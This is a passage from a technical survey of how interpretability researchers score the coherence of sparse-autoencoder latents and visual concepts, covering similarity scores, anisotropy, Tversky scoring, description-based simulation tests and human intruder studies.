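Paulo and Belrose suggest two explanations. Their encoder was very small, with 22 million parameters, and it embedded each excerpt as a whole, without any good way to focus on the tokens that activated the latent. The second explanation seems especially important, because an embedding of a whole excerpt will mostly reflect its subject, even if the latent responds only to the word "Tuesday". In the same study, a language model used a description of each latent to predict which whole excerpts would activate it. The resulting scores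 had a correlation of 0.50 with human accuracy, compared with 0.69 when the model judged highlighted tokens instead. Li and colleagues compared the activating tokens and their most important neighbours, which may be why their cosine similarity did better, although they also gave people a different task.

A larger study supports the MonoSemanticity score. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images, each with the 16 images that most activated one neuron or latent, and asked which set's images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They asked 1,000 such questions and took the majority of three answers to each. The majority chose the higher-scoring set 79% of the time. This fell to 56%, barely above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

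The score can therefore separate very uniform sets of top images from very mixed ones, but small differences in the score mean little. Like other studies that show people only top examples, this one did not test weaker activations. It also asked people to compare similarity, which is what the score measures, rather than shared meaning. Sixteen photographs of different tools in different settings might share the meaning "tool" and still be rated less similar than sixteen nearly identical photographs of a beach.

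### Why some encoders inflate the score

In many encoders, the embeddings all lie in a narrow part of the space or vary mostly along a few directions. This property, called anisotropy, can make unrelated inputs look similar. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If an encoder appends a 2 to both, giving (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), their cosine similarity rises to 0.8, even though the added number doesn't distinguish the inputs.

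In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of images from a varied collection in three image encoders. It was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each model and computed the MonoSemanticity score with that model's own embeddings. The scores followed the same order. A score of 0.5 would therefore be far above the average for random pairs in DINOv3, but slightly below it in CLIP.

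The same latents can also get very different scores from different encoders. Pach and colleagues scored the neurons and latents from one CLIP model twice, with DINOv2 embeddings and with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. The final-layer results for one of their autoencoders were:

| Encoder used for scoring | Average score, original neurons | Average score, SAE latents | Latents on a rescaled range |
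|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The latents score about fourteen times as high as the neurons with DINOv2 as the encoder, but only about a quarter higher with CLIP. The last column rescales each result so that the neurons' score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1, which removes most of the difference between the encoders.

The neurons' scores make a suitable zero point because they are close to the average similarity of all the images. Benson and colleagues call this average the uniform level, since any unit that responds equally to every image will score it. Ordinary neurons score close to the uniform level because they are at least moderately active on almost every image, so all pairs of images get nearly equal weight. A neuron's score of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that its top images are unrelated.

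A latent can score above the uniform level simply because it activates on few inputs. Benson and colleagues tested an autoencoder on the satellite data with decoder directions that were random and fixed during training. The amount by which its average score exceeded the uniform level was 83% to 87% of the amount for fully trained autoencoders on one set of embeddings, and 64% to 66% on another. Most of the score above the uniform level therefore came from sparsity, and less came from the directions learned in training.

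Anisotropy makes a fixed pass mark meaningless across encoders, but it may have little effect on the ranking of concepts within one encoder. In the human study by Pach and colleagues, CLIP scores matched people's judgments about as often as DINOv2 scores did, even though CLIP's baseline was much higher. Example embedding scoring subtracts the similarity to non-members, so anything the encoder adds equally to all pairs cancels out.

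For text, anisotropy can also affect how cosine ranks pairs by similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 encoders, using sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. On the nine anisotropic encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the labels, compared with 0.001 on the other ten. The successful alternatives compare the rank order of the numbers in two embeddings, or add up the absolute differences between them, so a few very large numbers can't dominate the result.

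When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the anisotropic encoders, cosine similarity recovered most of what it had lost. This supports anisotropy as the cause, though removing those directions also deletes anything else they represent. As a simple check, the paper suggests measuring the share of total variance in the most variable dimension and treating anything above 1% as a warning.

Most encoders trained to compare sentences pass this check, including the family of small encoders that Paulo and Belrose used. Anisotropy is therefore unlikely to explain their weak correlation with human judges. Embeddings taken directly from an ordinary language model are more likely to fail the check.

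### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which does not use an outside encoder. It represents each image by the set of latents that are active on it, and counts the latents that two images share. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data. For two images with sets of active latents A and B, the similarity is

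|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

where A \ B contains the latents that are active only on the first image. With α and β set to 1, as in their experiments, this is the number of shared latents divided by the number of latents active on either image. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it, from a random sample of up to 1,000 pairs.

Suppose a latent for wings is active on three images. The first two show birds. Latents for beaks, feathers and sky are also active on the first, and latents for beaks, feathers and branches are also active on the second. These two images share three of the five latents active on either, so their similarity is 0.6. The third image shows an aeroplane, and latents for sky, runways and metal are also active on it. It shares two of six latents with the first image and one of seven with the second, so the average similarity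 over all three pairs falls to 0.36.

Because the score uses only the presence or absence of latents, a shared direction in the embeddings can't inflate it directly. The gap between the three image models was smaller than with the MonoSemanticity score, although CLIP still came first in 13 of 18 comparisons. In DINOv3, where inflation is low, the two scores ranked latents similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders, while in CLIP they ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Anisotropy would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish which score is right when the two disagree.

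The main weakness of the Tversky score is that it evaluates a dictionary of latents using that same dictionary. Duplicate latents count as additional shared features. If two images share only the latent under test and each has three others, their similarity is 1/7, or 0.14. If the dictionary contains four copies of the shared latent, the similarity rises to 4/10, or 0.40, although the images haven't changed. Splitting the other latents into narrower ones can lower the similarity, because two images that once shared "dog" may now have "terrier" and "spaniel" instead.

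The number of active latents per image also affects the score. Any two images in the sample share at least the latent under test. If each has ten active latents and they share only that one, their similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents each, it is 1/127, or 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for one type of autoencoder when it was limited to ten active latents, and interpreted this as greater monosemanticity. Some of the difference may be due to the smaller number of active latents alone.

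Shared context raises the score, as well as shared meaning. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to occur with beaks and feathers, which is reasonable for photographs of birds. But the "Tuesday" latent has a single clear meaning and occurs in all kinds of text, so it would probably score low. A latent that responds to both waiters and parking spaces has two meanings, but it could score high in a collection of restaurant reviews because its excerpts share latents for food, prices and service.

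Latents with higher Tversky scores had less variation among the embeddings of their images, with correlations often stronger than −0.9. This doesn't settle whether the score measures shared meaning, because the autoencoder learned to rebuild those same embeddings from its active latents. Images with similar sets of active latents should therefore have similar embeddings whether or not they share a meaning.

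Another experiment removed the latents that mattered most to a classifier's recognition of an image class. Across the 18 autoencoders trained on CLIP, the average Tversky score had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy lost when four latents were removed, compared with 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. On DINOv3, the MonoSemanticity score had the slightly higher correlation, 0.89 against 0.88. These results compare whole autoencoders and measure how concentrated the information about a class is. They don't show that a high-scoring latent has only one meaning, and no human judges took part.

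Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking the variance of the embeddings, in case a high score comes from latents that merely occur together. This would help if the excerpts about waiters and those about parking spaces had clearly different embeddings. But if the encoder places them close together because both topics occur in restaurant reviews, the variance will be low too, and only someone who reads the excerpts will notice the two meanings.

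## Can a description of the concept predict which new excerpts belong?

A similarity score can show that a concept's excerpts are alike, but not what they have in common. A written description names the common meaning, and anyone can test it on excerpts that played no part in writing it. The test has three steps:

1. A person or a language model reads some of the concept's excerpts and writes a description.
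2. The tester sets aside other excerpts, both members and non-members, and hides their activations.
3. A judge who knows only the description predicts which of these excerpts activate the concept, or how strongly.

The description score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest version of this test is simulation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. OpenAI, where the team worked, said that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023)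 audited the descriptions of the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment and found a precision of only 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

Simulation can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research organisation, gave the example of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word stop", a judge who marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation, especially when most of the test excerpts are members of the latent. EleutherAI proposed two tests that include non-members and take less compute. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it.

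Paulo, Mallen and colleagues compared the three in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The costs below are for 100,000 latents with 100 excerpts each and Llama 70B as the judge.

| Test | The judge predicts | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the excerpt activates the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
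| Fuzzing | Whether the highlights are correct | $676 | 0.69 |

The human ratings cover only 81 descriptions, so fuzzing's lead may be due to chance. Detection and fuzzing also catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to the word "the" in legal documents, and its description is "the word 'the'". A judge can pass the fuzzing test by accepting highlights on "the" and rejecting the rest. The same description doesn't help the judge in detection, because almost every excerpt contains the word.

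### A protocol from 2026

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of simulation that works on whole documents. The method builds a classifier from a few selected SAE latents, and the simulation tests whether those latents are coherent. For each latent, Qwen2.5 14B reads the top documents and writes a one-sentence description. The same model is then given only this description and twenty new documents, ten that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly or not at all. It predicts how strongly each document activates the latent, and the score is the correlation between these ratings and the real activations.

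With latents from Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for sentences from medical abstracts. Samples from all the active latents averaged 0.33 and 0.45, respectively. With the smaller Gemma-3-1B, no average was above 0.16.

A description can miss half of the strong documents and still reach a correlation above 0.5. If the ten strong documents all have an activation of 1 and the other ten have 0, a description that fits only five of the strong documents, and none of the others, gives a correlation of 0.58. The averages also leave out any latent whose twenty documents all get the same rating from the judge, because the correlation is then undefined. A description that can't separate any of the documents has failed, so leaving it out may inflate the average.

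### When the description is too broad

Many detection tests report balanced accuracy, which gives members and non-members equal weight. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines it as

score = ½ (TP / members + TN / non-members)

TP is the number of members that the judge accepts, and TN is the number of non-members that the judge rejects. Guessing gives 50%.

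Suppose a concept is described as "money", but every excerpt in it gives advice about mortgages. Every member mentions money, so the judge accepts them all. If 5% of the randomly chosen non-members also mention money, the judge wrongly accepts those and rejects the other 95%. The score is ½ (100% + 95%), or 97.5%, although the description doesn't mention mortgages. If the tester chooses only non-members that mention money, such as excerpts about wages and pocket money, the judge accepts everything and the score falls to 50%.

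The high score is misleading for anyone who wants to use the description to find members. In a collection of 100,000 excerpts, of which 100 give mortgage advice, "money" would match those 100 and 4,995 others, so only about 2% of the matches would be members.

A description that is too narrow scores much lower. For example, "fixed-rate mortgages" scores 80% if it fits 60% of the members and no non-members. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes this bias in detection and fuzzing, which give high scores to descriptions that are exactly right or slightly too broad.

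The bias is reversed when a language model writes new texts from the description and the tester measures whether they activate the concept. Asked for texts about money, the model might write about inflation, wages and gambling, and few of these texts would activate a mortgage latent. But a description that covers only part of the concept could pass, because all the new texts would come from that part. A description that is too broad could also pass if the pass mark is lenient. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) counts a description as faithful if the texts written to activate the latent have a higher average activation than neutral texts, so "money" could pass because of a single text about mortgages.

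Hard negatives are the most direct remedy for broad descriptions. EleutherAI looked for them among the excerpts of latents with similar directions, but the early version of its method didn't properly account for latents that are active on the same text. An excerpt that activates a neighbouring latent may also belong to the concept being tested.

Another check is to score each concept with descriptions written for other concepts. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) did this for concepts from models that control robots, using video clips instead of excerpts. One concept's own description had an AUC of 0.97, but descriptions of other concepts reached 0.92 because several concepts involved similar object movements. Without this comparison, 0.97 would have looked like strong evidence for that particular description. Across all 12 cases, the concept's own description beat the others by an average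 of 0.17.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may come from a problem with the concept, the description or the judge. In the invented cases below, none of the non-members are about tennis or tax law.

| Members | Description | Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half tennis, half tax law | "tennis" | Perfect | 75% |
| All tennis, half of it at Wimbledon | "tennis at Wimbledon" | Perfect | 75% |
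| All tennis | "tennis" | Wrong a quarter of the time | 75% |
| Half tennis, half tax law | "tennis or tax law" | Perfect | 100% |

The first three scores are identical, but only the first concept is mixed. You can tell the three concepts apart by reading the members the judge rejected. In the first concept they are all about tax law, in the second they are about other tennis tournaments, and in the third they look just like the members the judge accepted.

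Good concepts sometimes get poor descriptions. In the AnyBottle study, an automated system named one image concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the concept's top images seem to show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the concept consistently responds to mechanical parts with a handle, and that the name is too specific.

The description also depends on which excerpts it is written from. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from top examples tend to be narrow and to fail on weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples across the whole activation range cover more members but are sometimes too vague to be useful.

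Weak judges can also miss clear examples of a concept. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had several language models rate whether texts expressed a described concept, and used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard. On texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed 93% of the time, while one with a billion parameters agreed only 21% of the time.

Puri and colleagues use several scores to try to separate some of these causes. Clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the latent or neuron. Purity measures whether the real texts that activate it most strongly fit the description. In one example, a neuron or latent described as "belt" responded to the expression "under someone's belt". Purity was high because the real texts contained the word, but clarity was low because new texts about belts rarely used the expression. High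 clarity with low purity suggests a second meaning that the description leaves out.

A single concept's score also depends heavily on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For detection, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 when only the wording of the descriptions changed, but 0.18 and 0.07 when the tester drew a new random set of activating excerpts. The ten or twenty best latents in one draw were hardly more likely than the others to be among the best in the next. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even of wording.

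Averages over many latents were much more stable, so description scores are more useful for assessing a whole dictionary than for choosing individual concepts. Averaging a latent's score over several draws would make it more reliable, but by the standard formula for the reliability of an average, reaching 0.75, the level van der Ben and colleagues call good, would take 14 draws for one model and 40 for the other.

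### What a high score can mean

The last row of the table shows why a high score can't establish that a concept has one meaning. "Tennis or tax law" predicts the members perfectly because it lists both meanings. Puri and colleagues explicitly allow a latent to cover entirely unrelated topics, as long as the description includes all of them. That is a sensible standard for a description, but it doesn't test semantic homogeneity.

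Real descriptions can list several alternatives without using the word "or". The Kronecker study reports a latent described as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", with scores of 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Perhaps these elements share a function in news reports, but these scores can't show that. Someone would have to test each part of the list separately and ask whether the parts belong together.

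A description can also omit a concept's second meaning with little effect on its score. If 90% of a concept's excerpts are about tennis and 10% are about tax law, the description "tennis" still scores 95%. Puri and colleagues found a similar problem with simulation in Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons in the top tenth by simulation score were barely above average on clarity and below average on purity. Even dictionaries whose directions are partly random can get high scores, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, high scores are limited evidence that training has found anything.

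### Several descriptions for one latent

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) describes latents with several meanings as routine in sparse autoencoders. A method that writes only one description for such a latent has to leave out some of the meanings or cover them with a vague phrase, so it makes sense to look for multiple meanings before writing a description.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces PRISM, a method that writes five descriptions of each neuron or latent. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's or latent's activations, embeds them and sorts them into five clusters with k-means. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron or latent counts as monosemantic. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's earlier work had labelled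 "possibly monosemantic", received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. Nearly all the descriptions of another neuron mentioned units of time.

A language model wrote texts from a description, and the AUC in the table below compares a neuron's activations on those texts with its activations on ordinary texts.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
|---|---|
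| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| Descriptions from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| Descriptions from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |
| One description per neuron, by the method of Bills and colleagues | 0.64 |

The gap between 0.85 and 0.64 exaggerates PRISM's advantage, because it compares the best of five descriptions with a single one. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons also reaches 0.65. Comparing 0.85 with that 0.65 is fairer, and shows that PRISM's descriptions contain information about their neurons. But scoring only the best description doesn't test whether the other four are right, or whether the five together cover everything the neuron responds to.

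PRISM did much worse on sparse autoencoders. Its best descriptions had an AUC of 0.57 for latents from GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for latents from Gemma, no better than a method that wrote one description. The five descriptions for each Gemma latent were also the most alike of any group, which is meant to indicate a single meaning. But their AUC is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they may all be wrong. Agreement between descriptions is therefore useful only when they also predict activations. PRISM also does not test weaker activations.

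### Does a shared meaning have to fit into words?

All these tests assume that someone can write the meaning down. Paulo and Belrose reject that assumption in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell which examples activate it, even if no short phrase captures it. They argue that description scores reflect the quality of the description and the judge as well as the latent, and that showing people other members is enough. As evidence, they report that people often found the intruder without a description.

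Some meanings are probably hard to describe. The PRISM study lists complex grammatical structures and algorithms as examples, and every description Zhang and colleagues tried failed for the latent that means roughly "the letter near the start". A low description score is therefore not enough to reject such a concept.

Finding the intruder without a description is weaker evidence than Paulo and Belrose suggest, because a judge can do it even when the concept has two meanings. Two judges can also succeed by noticing different properties, and nobody would know unless they said what they noticed.

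The case for a description is that other people can use it to prove the claim wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that explanations of neural networks should make testable predictions, be concise and be hard to vary, which means that nobody can easily adjust them to fit contrary evidence. They express the last requirement as a balance between accuracy and complexity:

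hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score that weighs accuracy against complexity. For concept descriptions, this rule discourages adding "or tax law" to "tennis" to cover one stray excerpt. But if half of the excerpts are about tax law, the extra words improve accuracy enough to justify the added complexity. A concise, testable description can therefore still have two unrelated parts.

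A judge can also sort new excerpts using only a set of examples, but the examples leave the concept's boundary unclear. If they are all English sentences about living rooms, the judge can't tell whether a French one should count. A written description can settle this, and a tester needs one to choose hard negatives or look for missing members. People can reasonably report that a concept's excerpts seem to share something they can't name, but anyone who plans to remove a concept from a model because of its meaning needs a description that others have tried to refute.

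## How are groups of image regions checked?

People can look through image regions, search them for intruders and describe them, just as they can with excerpts. But regions can resemble each other in more ways, such as colour, texture, position in the picture, background or the object they belong to. Ten patches from photos of brown horses may form a group because they are brown, hairy, part of a horse or surrounded by grass. A judge can spot an intruder by noticing any of these properties, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the judge noticed.

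The result also depends on how the tester displays a region. A patch of brown hair cut out of its photo could belong to a horse, a dog or a winter coat. The patch is easy to recognise within the photo, but the judge may then be recognising the whole horse, or the field, instead of whatever the network responds to. A rectangle around the region can also mislead. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show a case where the network responded to irrelevant background, but the usual rectangle also included part of the main subject. They outlined the most active area instead.

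Some latents are not tied to one place in the image, so they have no clear region to outline. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports such latents and warns that the usual display of top images or patches may not explain them.

### ACE

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) was an early method for finding visual concepts without labels. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, set three requirements for its concepts:

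- Meaningfulness: each example means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings.
- Coherency: the examples look alike and differ from the examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the network needs the concept to predict the class correctly.

Coherency combines semantic homogeneity with distinctness, but defines both by how things look, so a group of different tools could fail.

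The team applied ACE to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos with 1,000 class labels. For each of 100 classes, the method works as follows:

1. Take 50 photos of the class, for example police vans.
2. Divide each photo into segments three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, their parts and textures.
3. Enlarge each segment to the size the network expects, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the embedding at a late layer.
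4. Sort the embeddings into 25 clusters with k-means.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre and discard the others.
6. Drop clusters that have few members or come from only a few photos.
7. Estimate each remaining concept's importance, as the share of the class's photos whose prediction score rises when their embeddings move slightly in the concept's direction.

The grey filling keeps the rest of the photo out of the clustering, although a segment can itself be a piece of background, such as asphalt. Fifty photos with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments. Step 5 keeps at most 1,000 of them, in 25 clusters of up to 40, so ACE discards at least 86%.

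### What ACE's human studies measured

In the first study, 30 people looked at six images at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants picked correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones.

The second study also had 30 participants and 15 scored questions. Each question showed four segments from one concept, along with the photos they came from, and four random segments from photos of the same class. Participants chose the concept's segments as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most frequent word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions came from the two most frequent words.

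In the intruder test, participants made about 3 mistakes in 450 answers for ACE and 12 for the hand-labelled concepts. Both results are too close to perfect to support a comparison. ACE may have done slightly better because segments near a cluster's centre look almost the same, while hand-labelled examples of a wheel vary.

The number of concepts matters more here than the number of answers. If the 15 concepts were a random sample and all were coherent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of ACE's concepts that are incoherent would be 18%. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, though never among the five most important for a class. A sample of important concepts would therefore look more coherent than ACE's output as a whole.

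The result is also limited because participants judged only the segments that remained after outlier removal. In a later experiment on importance, the team divided 1,000 new photos into segments and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They mention no outlier removal here, so these concepts were probably more mixed than those in the human studies.

The 95.6% result is also weak evidence, because the alternative was a set of segments with no intended theme. But the 56% result is better than it looks. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both names can fit the same segments at different levels of detail, so disagreement about the name doesn't show that a concept is mixed. The photos beside the segments may also have influenced the names.

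ACE scored much lower in a larger test. Davoodi and colleagues compared it with six other methods on photos of birds, cars, and cats and dogs with their wild relatives. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk accepted 53% of ACE's regions as relevant, meaning that they showed identifying parts of the subject. The workers judged two regions from the same ACE concept to be conceptually similar only 31% of the time. This was the lowest rate of the seven methods, and the highest was 43%.

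These questions were stricter than an intruder test. A uniform group of grass patches would fail the first question, because grass doesn't identify a bird. For the second, workers saw two pairs and could choose one, both or neither, so they could pass over a fairly similar pair for a more similar one. The datasets and the underlying network also differed from those in the original study. Still, a concept whose intruders are nearly always easy to find may contain regions that people wouldn't call similar.

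### Can people learn a group from examples?

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested whether people can learn a group well enough to recognise new members. They used whole ImageNet photos, embedded by two networks trained without labels. One network, SeLa, also sorts photos into groups. The other, MoCo, does not, so they clustered its embeddings with k-means. They obtained 3,000 groups from each network.

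Participants saw ten photos from a group and two new photos, and chose the new photo that fitted the group better, so guessing would be right half the time. The wrong option was either a random photo from outside the group or a hard negative, taken from the group with the most similar centre.

The team also measured how well each group matched the ImageNet labels:

purity = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels in the group, which is zero when every photo has the same label. A purity of 0.5 means the labels are as varied as about 32 equally common ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven purity bands, each based on 600 answers.

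| Purity | SeLa, random photo | SeLa, hard negative | MoCo, random photo | MoCo, hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

When the wrong option was a random photo, people did almost as well on groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 as on ImageNet classes, where they scored 99.0%. These groups are as varied as a group split evenly among 16 to 32 labels, so many of them may have a theme that ImageNet doesn't label. But mixed groups can also pass this test. If half of a group shows cats and half shows cars, ten examples will almost always include both, and it's then easy to see that a new photo of a cat fits better than a photo of a tree. This is even easier than finding an intruder in an evenly mixed concept.

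Hard negatives lowered the scores sharply. People would reach 72.2% accuracy if they knew the answer to 44% of the questions and guessed the rest. Nearly all the photos in the purest groups share a label, so the lower scores don't mean that these groups are mixed. The networks formed three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, so the nearest group often shows much the same thing. A low score with hard negatives may therefore mean that two uniform groups are near duplicates.

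In other cases, people can see how neighbouring groups differ. SeLa separated indoor from beach volleyball, which ImageNet combines under one label, and close portraits of snow leopards from full-body views. Each pair shows the same object with a different background or framing. "Volleyball" would be a correct name for both volleyball groups, but it would leave out the difference between them.

Laina and colleagues repeated the test with a written description in place of the ten photos. For SeLa's least pure groups, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 84.2%. Many of the least pure groups consist of blurry or grainy photos, and people may focus on the subjects of such photos until they read a description such as "low quality photo". But for MoCo's least pure groups, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.3%.

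### Names for visual concepts

Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, find the directions along which a layer's embeddings vary most, rank them by their influence on a class, and cluster the top images for each direction. To check the resulting concepts, they asked thirty participants ten intruder questions. Each question showed four images from one concept and one from another, all masked to leave only the most active fifth of the image visible. Participants picked the intruder 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

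Participants also named concepts and said whether they agreed with names from other participants. Agreement was above 91% on every question but lower for concepts from dog breeds, because people disagreed about which animal was shown. A patch of fur or part of a head may not be enough to identify an animal. The 91% can't be compared with ACE's 56%, since it is much easier to accept a reasonable name than to think of the same one.

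One direction for the class "police van" responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs' chests. Clustering its top images produced two concepts, one for police markings and one for dog fur. The name "police van" sounds right for the class, and a person who saw only images of vans would have no reason to doubt it.

In *Coherence Evaluation of Visual Concepts with Objects and Language*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) developed SOLaCE to avoid the cost of human judges. It assigns words to visual concepts and uses them to rate how meaningful each concept is. They considered whether object names are enough or whether the vocabulary should include more abstract meanings. They report that the automatic ratings agree closely with those from a user study, and they released 2,600 human ratings for checking new measures.

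The vocabulary affects what such a test can detect. If it contains only object names, a group of striped surfaces or blurry photos has no suitable label and may look meaningless. But some word in a large enough vocabulary will fit almost any small group. Testing the chosen word on new regions would help show whether it fit the first ones only by chance.

### Human tests from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies still show participants whole images. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people 18 questions each about concepts from their own method, LCBM, and an older one, BotCL. Participants did better with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25 percentage points at finding an intruder and up to 64 points at choosing the image that completes a set. These are maximum gaps, not averages, but they suggest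 that completing a set can expose weak concepts that an intruder test would miss.

One LCBM concept consists of close-up photos of small animals. When participants see whole images, we can't tell whether they noticed the animals or the close-up framing. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter intruder test, in which 73 participants each answered 30 questions. The intruder came from a different concept of the same image class. If every image comes from a photo of a car, for example, participants can't find the intruder just by noticing that the others come from cars.

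*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) measured how much marking the region helps. Its 38 volunteers looked at ten top images for each concept and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. For some concepts, the display also marked the pixels responsible for the activation. Marking raised the ratings by about 0.5 points for concepts from early layers, which tend to represent simple patterns. The largest increases included 3.0 points for a concept that responds to backgrounds and 2.5 for one that responds to upward curves. Without the marks, people naturally looked at the objects in the photos.

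The average gain may be exaggerated because the plotted comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without marks, and ratings selected for being low tend to rise when measured again. But chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 3 points, so a low rating for whole images can result from how they are displayed.

Marked regions can also make a test too easy. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) describes a survey in which 32 people saw 20 groups of three images with heatmaps and decided whether the heatmap in each image marked a valid part of a named object. For a car, a tyre, a windscreen or the entire car would each count. A group that marks a tyre in one photo and a roof in the next would therefore pass, so the survey tests whether a concept's regions fall on the named object, not whether they share a narrower meaning.

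In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapt the simulation test for language models to images. They divide each image into 16 squares and have a model write a caption for each square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five top-activating images and describes the latent. It then predicts the activation of every square in five other top-activating images and five random ones.

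Sixteen people did the same task for two latents. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real activations for a latent named "branches" and 0.63 for one named "water", compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across the 14 images, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A separate comparison on bird photos gave more decisive evidence that the predictions depended on what was in each square, because the average score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 with shuffled ones.

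The team also compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset, and found no strong correlation between this description score and the MonoSemanticity score. The combination with the highest MonoSemanticity score, 0.106, had a description score of only 0.16. The one with the highest description score, 0.43, had a MonoSemanticity score of 0.001. The very low MonoSemanticity scores may partly reflect the formula as printed, which penalises latents that are rarely active. Even so, researchers who reported only one score could reach opposite conclusions about which autoencoder is better, depending on the score they chose.

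### Separating a region from its background

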